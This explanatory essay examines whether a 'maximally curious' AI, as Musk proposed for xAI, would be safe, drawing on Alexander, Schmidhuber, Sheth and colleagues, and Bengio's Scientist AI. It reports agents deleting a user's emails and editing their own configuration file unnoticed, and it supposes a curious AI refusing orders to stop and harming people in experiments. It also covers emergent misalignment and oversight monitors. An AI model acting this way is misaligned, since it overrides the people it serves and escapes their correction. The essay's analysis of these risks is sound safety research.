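Cannell thinks curiosity can make an AI system powerful but not safe. Elon Musk, by contrast, said when he launched the AI company xAI in 2023 that a sufficiently curious AI would preserve humanity because humans are interesting. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the first curious agents, had already made a similar prediction.

### Musk's argument

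Musk gave an early version of this argument in April 2023, when he announced TruthGPT, a planned rival to ChatGPT. He said an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to eradicate humans, because they are an interesting part of it, just as humans would not exterminate chimpanzees (The Decoder, 2023). In July, he said xAI would train its models to be "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking", and that he expected such an AI to be "pro-humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined, according to another Fortune report (2023).

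He also avoided the obvious alternative of teaching an AI morality, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to teach and because he worried that a model that learns to be good also learns how to be bad. People call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi.

His argument needs four claims:

1. Developers can give an AI the overriding goal of understanding the universe.
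2. The AI will find humans more interesting than anything it could replace them with.
3. It will stay interested in them.
4. Because it is interested in them, it will keep them alive and well.

Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He liked the spirit of the plan, but argued that developers could not carry it out and that the result would be bad if they did. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies rarely fare well as a result.

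### Are humans the most interesting thing?

Musk compared humanity with lifeless rock, but a superintelligence could turn that rock into something else. Alexander asks whether intelligent lizard-people would be more interesting than humans, and suspects they would start to seem so to a superintelligence that had studied humans for a thousand years.

The answer also depends on which curiosity formula the AI has. By Claude Shannon's classic estimate, a letter of English text carries about 1 bit of information, so a novel of 500,000 letters carries about 500,000 bits. One frame of random black-and-white static on a million-pixel screen carries 1,000,000 bits, so an agent rewarded for surprise would get more reward from the static than from the novel. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would similarly favor something people would find very boring. The maze agents that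 kept changing channels on their television are a real example.

Rewards for learning progress or information gain can avoid this problem, but they would still favour whichever facts about people the AI learned most from, and these might not be the things people value in themselves. Alexander imagines an AI that finds fingerprints the most complex thing about humans and grows a trillion fingers in vats.

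### Would the interest last?

An agent that wants only to learn the fixed rules of its world eventually runs out of things to learn, because the total information it can gain is limited. Schmidhuber accepts this, saying in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Juergen Schmidhuber* that AIs will at first be fascinated by life and by the civilization that produced them, and will lose interest once they understand it. He still finds this reassuring, because in the long run there would be "some sort of protection through lack of interest".

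One reply is that humanity isn't a fixed subject, since people keep inventing things. A definition from research on open-ended AI makes this idea precise. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, take it from earlier work by Edward Hughes and colleagues. A system is open-ended for an observer if its products are both novel and learnable. Write $e(m,n)$ for the observer's average error in predicting the products of time $n$ when it has seen everything up to time $m$ and nothing since. Novelty means that for every time $n$ after $m$ there is a still later time $k$ whose products the observer predicts even less well:

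$$e(m,k) > e(m,n)$$

Learnability means that seeing more of the history helps. Whenever $n$ falls between $m$ and $k$,

$$e(n,k) < e(m,k)$$

Suppose an AI stops reading newspapers in 2030. It predicts the 2031 papers with an error of 2 bits per word and the 2040 papers with an error of 3. If it had kept reading until 2039, its error on the 2040 papers would have been 2.2. If this pattern continued, humanity would be open-ended for that AI, and it could keep earning a reward for learning indefinitely. Random static isn't open-ended because reading more of it doesn't improve the AI's predictions.

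This is probably the best defence of Musk's third claim, but other AIs would be open-ended too, and Schmidhuber expects AIs to find one another more interesting than they find humans. A superintelligence might also foresee most of what people would invent.

### Schmidhuber's version

Schmidhuber's prediction relies on most AIs leaving Earth. In his 2017 *Scientific American* essay *Falling Walls*, he says that some AIs will stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it, but that most will be drawn to space. Space has far more resources, since the Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects robot factories to transform the solar system and eventually the galaxy, and he doesn't promise people much of a role in this. He writes that humans should be seen as a step towards greater complexity, not as "the crown of creation".

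In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he dismissed the idea that AIs would exterminate us. He said that people are much smarter than frogs, and there are still lots of frogs. He also conceded that humans have accidentally wiped out many species. That concession matters more than the comparison with frogs, since about two in five amphibian species are threatened with extinction, mostly because people want their habitat for something else. An AI that had lost interest in humans would pose the same kind of threat.

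Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that cared about people even slightly could easily leave us that share. But an agent that valued only information would have no reason to do so once it had finished learning about us.

Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, also says that AIs that cannot set their own goals will never be as smart as those that can. He still expects future AI scientists to be "super interested" in how they emerged from civilization. According to the notes for a podcast interview by Tim Scarfe, he also expects AIs to be motivated to protect life. But the notes are a summary, and in the statements quoted here he predicts interest rather than care.

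### Interest and welfare

Even if an AI stayed interested in humans forever, it might not treat them well. Alexander points out that it could find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. Scientists have occasionally kept colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

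Asked by The Hindu whether AIs could learn ethics, Schmidhuber said that we let children be curious and explore, and punish them when they burn ants with a lens. Though he did not intend it to, his example shows that children can be curious about ants and still harm them, and that it takes someone else's values to protect the ants.

A better reply to Alexander comes from the theory of knowledge-seeking agents. Such an agent avoids traps because they stop it from learning, and destroying a rich source of information would similarly limit what it could learn. An AI that still had much to learn from humanity would therefore have a reason to preserve humanity. But this reason protects the species much better than it protects any one person. Alexander imagines the AI dissecting a few thousand people to learn the basic principles. Four thousand people are one in two million of the world's population,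 so the AI would lose very little future information by killing them. If it could scan people and simulate them accurately enough, it might not need the living population at all.

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free humans are an inefficient way to produce truths. The strength of this argument depends on which truths the AI wants. If it wanted to know what free people would do next, it would need free people or a very good simulation of them.

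### Can developers make an AI curious?

"Maximally curious" could also mean two things. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* distinguishes valuing truth because it helps achieve other goals from valuing truth for itself, as a child who loves dinosaurs does. An AI of the first kind has some other goal, and its safety depends on that goal, so Musk's argument needs the second kind.

Alexander doubts that developers could reliably produce the curiosity they intend. Suppose they reward an AI whenever it acts curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. Many goals would fit that behaviour. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve by emptying the solar system. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and so forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated.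 A policy need not pursue what it was rewarded for, and this problem applies to any goal that developers try to train. Alexander says it isn't worse for xAI than for other companies, but he thinks that near misses are unusually nasty when the target is curiosity.

He prefers an AI that follows orders, partly because people can correct it. Someone could order it to be maximally curious and then order it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI that was maximally curious from the start would have no reason to obey the order to stop. Order-following AI is also useful for office work now, so developers can find its faults before it becomes very capable.

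Musk could answer that an obedient AI gives enormous power to whoever gives the orders. Alexander acknowledges the worry, but replies that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal, and couldn't take the choice back. He thinks people with superintelligent advisers might later agree on a single safe goal, or everyone might have an AI with different orders, much as people have different goals today. He considers this more likely to go well than choosing one goal now. The second possibility depends on the technology spreading widely, which Musk has no particular reason to count on.

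Alexander said there was little evidence for the Waluigi effect, since ChatGPT had been heavily trained against Nazism and had not become a Nazi. The evidence changed somewhat in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning users and it began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. Training a model on one bad habit can therefore change its behaviour much more widely. It doesn't follow that training it to be good does the same, and Alexander's other reply still stands, because a curious AI could flip too and come to prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

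### What agents have done so far

Some of these concerns resemble problems seen in trained agents, but none of the experiments involved agents that could understand people or endanger them.

| Concern | Closest observation | What remains argument |
|---|---|---|
| The AI prefers something worthless to people | Curious agents got stuck on random television channels | That a superintelligence would have such a crude form of curiosity |
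| The AI loses interest | An information seeker wandered at random once it knew its maze | That an AI could finish learning about humanity |
| The AI removes whatever it cannot predict | Agents rewarded for certainty froze a bouncing box and shot Doom monsters | That it would do this to people |
| The AI learns by harming others | Novelty-seeking robots jumped off cliffs, harming only themselves | That it would choose harmful experiments on people |
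| Curiosity becomes the AI's lasting goal | None | The whole claim, which Musk's plan also needs |

The last row is a problem for both sides. If training doesn't reliably turn a curiosity reward into a goal, an AI rewarded for curiosity might become neither the fly-dissecting scientist that Alexander fears nor the admirer of humanity that Musk hopes for.

### Novelty-seeking as a hazard

Researchers who want AI to keep inventing things have tended to treat undirected curiosity as something to control. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses open-ended search, which sets up conditions for continual innovation instead of optimising a fixed objective. An early example is Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs in which evolution began with one hand-written program and produced parasites, then parasites of the parasites.

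They distinguish three kinds of aim that can come apart:

- The ideal objective is what the designer hopes for, such as a beneficial general intelligence.
- The explicit incentive is what the search rewards, such as survival or novelty.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents themselves pursue.

In ordinary training, the designer tries to reward the outcome they want. In open-ended search, the reward is often only a guess about what conditions will lead to good outcomes, so the designer has less control. Musk's plan is similarly indirect, because he wants people to flourish but proposes to reward curiosity.

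Ecoffet and colleagues don't think a gap between reward and goal is always bad. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet humans came to value justice, art and intellectual life, and they can question their own desires. An AI might likewise outgrow its incentives. This is a hopeful argument for Musk's proposal, although people who outgrow their instincts don't all arrive at good values.

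The evidence from nature about control is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but people who released cane toads in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they had brought the toads in for. The paper therefore proposes experiments rather than rules. In one, researchers would copy a search partway through, run the copies separately and measure how far they diverge. In another, a search would have to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. The second is hard because an agent may not know that an action is harmful until somebody has tried it.

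Sheth and colleagues argue more strongly for caution. By their definition, an open-ended system keeps producing things that an observer with a fixed model can't predict, so a safety check made today may not cover what the system produces later. They propose limiting exploration to behaviour close to what is known to be safe, capping how much each output may differ from the last, and using oversight systems that adapt along with the AI. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third.

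But an unpredictable system isn't necessarily dangerous. A program that composed new melodies forever would meet their definition and might never harm anyone. Their definition of an expired safety check doesn't show how often checks expire, and they argue for the trilemma without proving it.

Sheth and colleagues take their real-world evidence from reports about OpenClaw, a language-model agent that can act on a user's computer. When one agent's memory filled up, it lost an instruction to ask before acting and started deleting the user's emails. Another reportedly added instructions to its own configuration file every night, which people noticed only two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues call these incidents precursors of open-ended AI. Neither agent is known to have been seeking novelty, so the incidents are evidence about long-running agents in general, not about curiosity.

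### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also wants AI that seeks to understand the world, but does not act on it. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which has two main parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty. Fortune (2025) reports that his nonprofit, LawZero, started with $30 million to build "non-agentic" AI that could help keep other companies' systems safe. For example, it could estimate how likely an agent's proposed action was to cause harm, so that its operators could block the action if the risk was too high.

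The doubtful coin example from the theory of knowledge seekers shows how a Scientist AI differs from a curious agent. A knowledge seeker calculates that it would gain 0.31 bits of information on average by flipping the coin, so it flips it. A Scientist AI would calculate the same number if asked, but would have no preference about whether anyone flipped the coin. It therefore has no reason to dissect people, however much it would learn from doing so.

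This answers most of Alexander's objections to a curious AI, but three problems remain. One is that somebody could ask the system for the most informative experiment, have robots carry it out, feed back the results and repeat. The combination would be a knowledge seeker, even though the part that answers questions has no goals.

A system's answers can also change the world. If it predicts that a bank will fail and people believe it, they may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A system trained to make accurate predictions could then learn to favour self-fulfilling ones. Designers would have to train it without rewarding such effects.

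The third problem is the one Alexander raised about curiosity. A design that specifies no goals doesn't guarantee that the trained network has none, so someone would have to test for them. Goldman (2026) reported in January that Bengio, who had long warned about AI systems that deceive people and try to preserve themselves, had become more optimistic "by a big margin" because of his new research. That is his judgement of his own approach, and it would take tests on capable systems to tell whether he is right.
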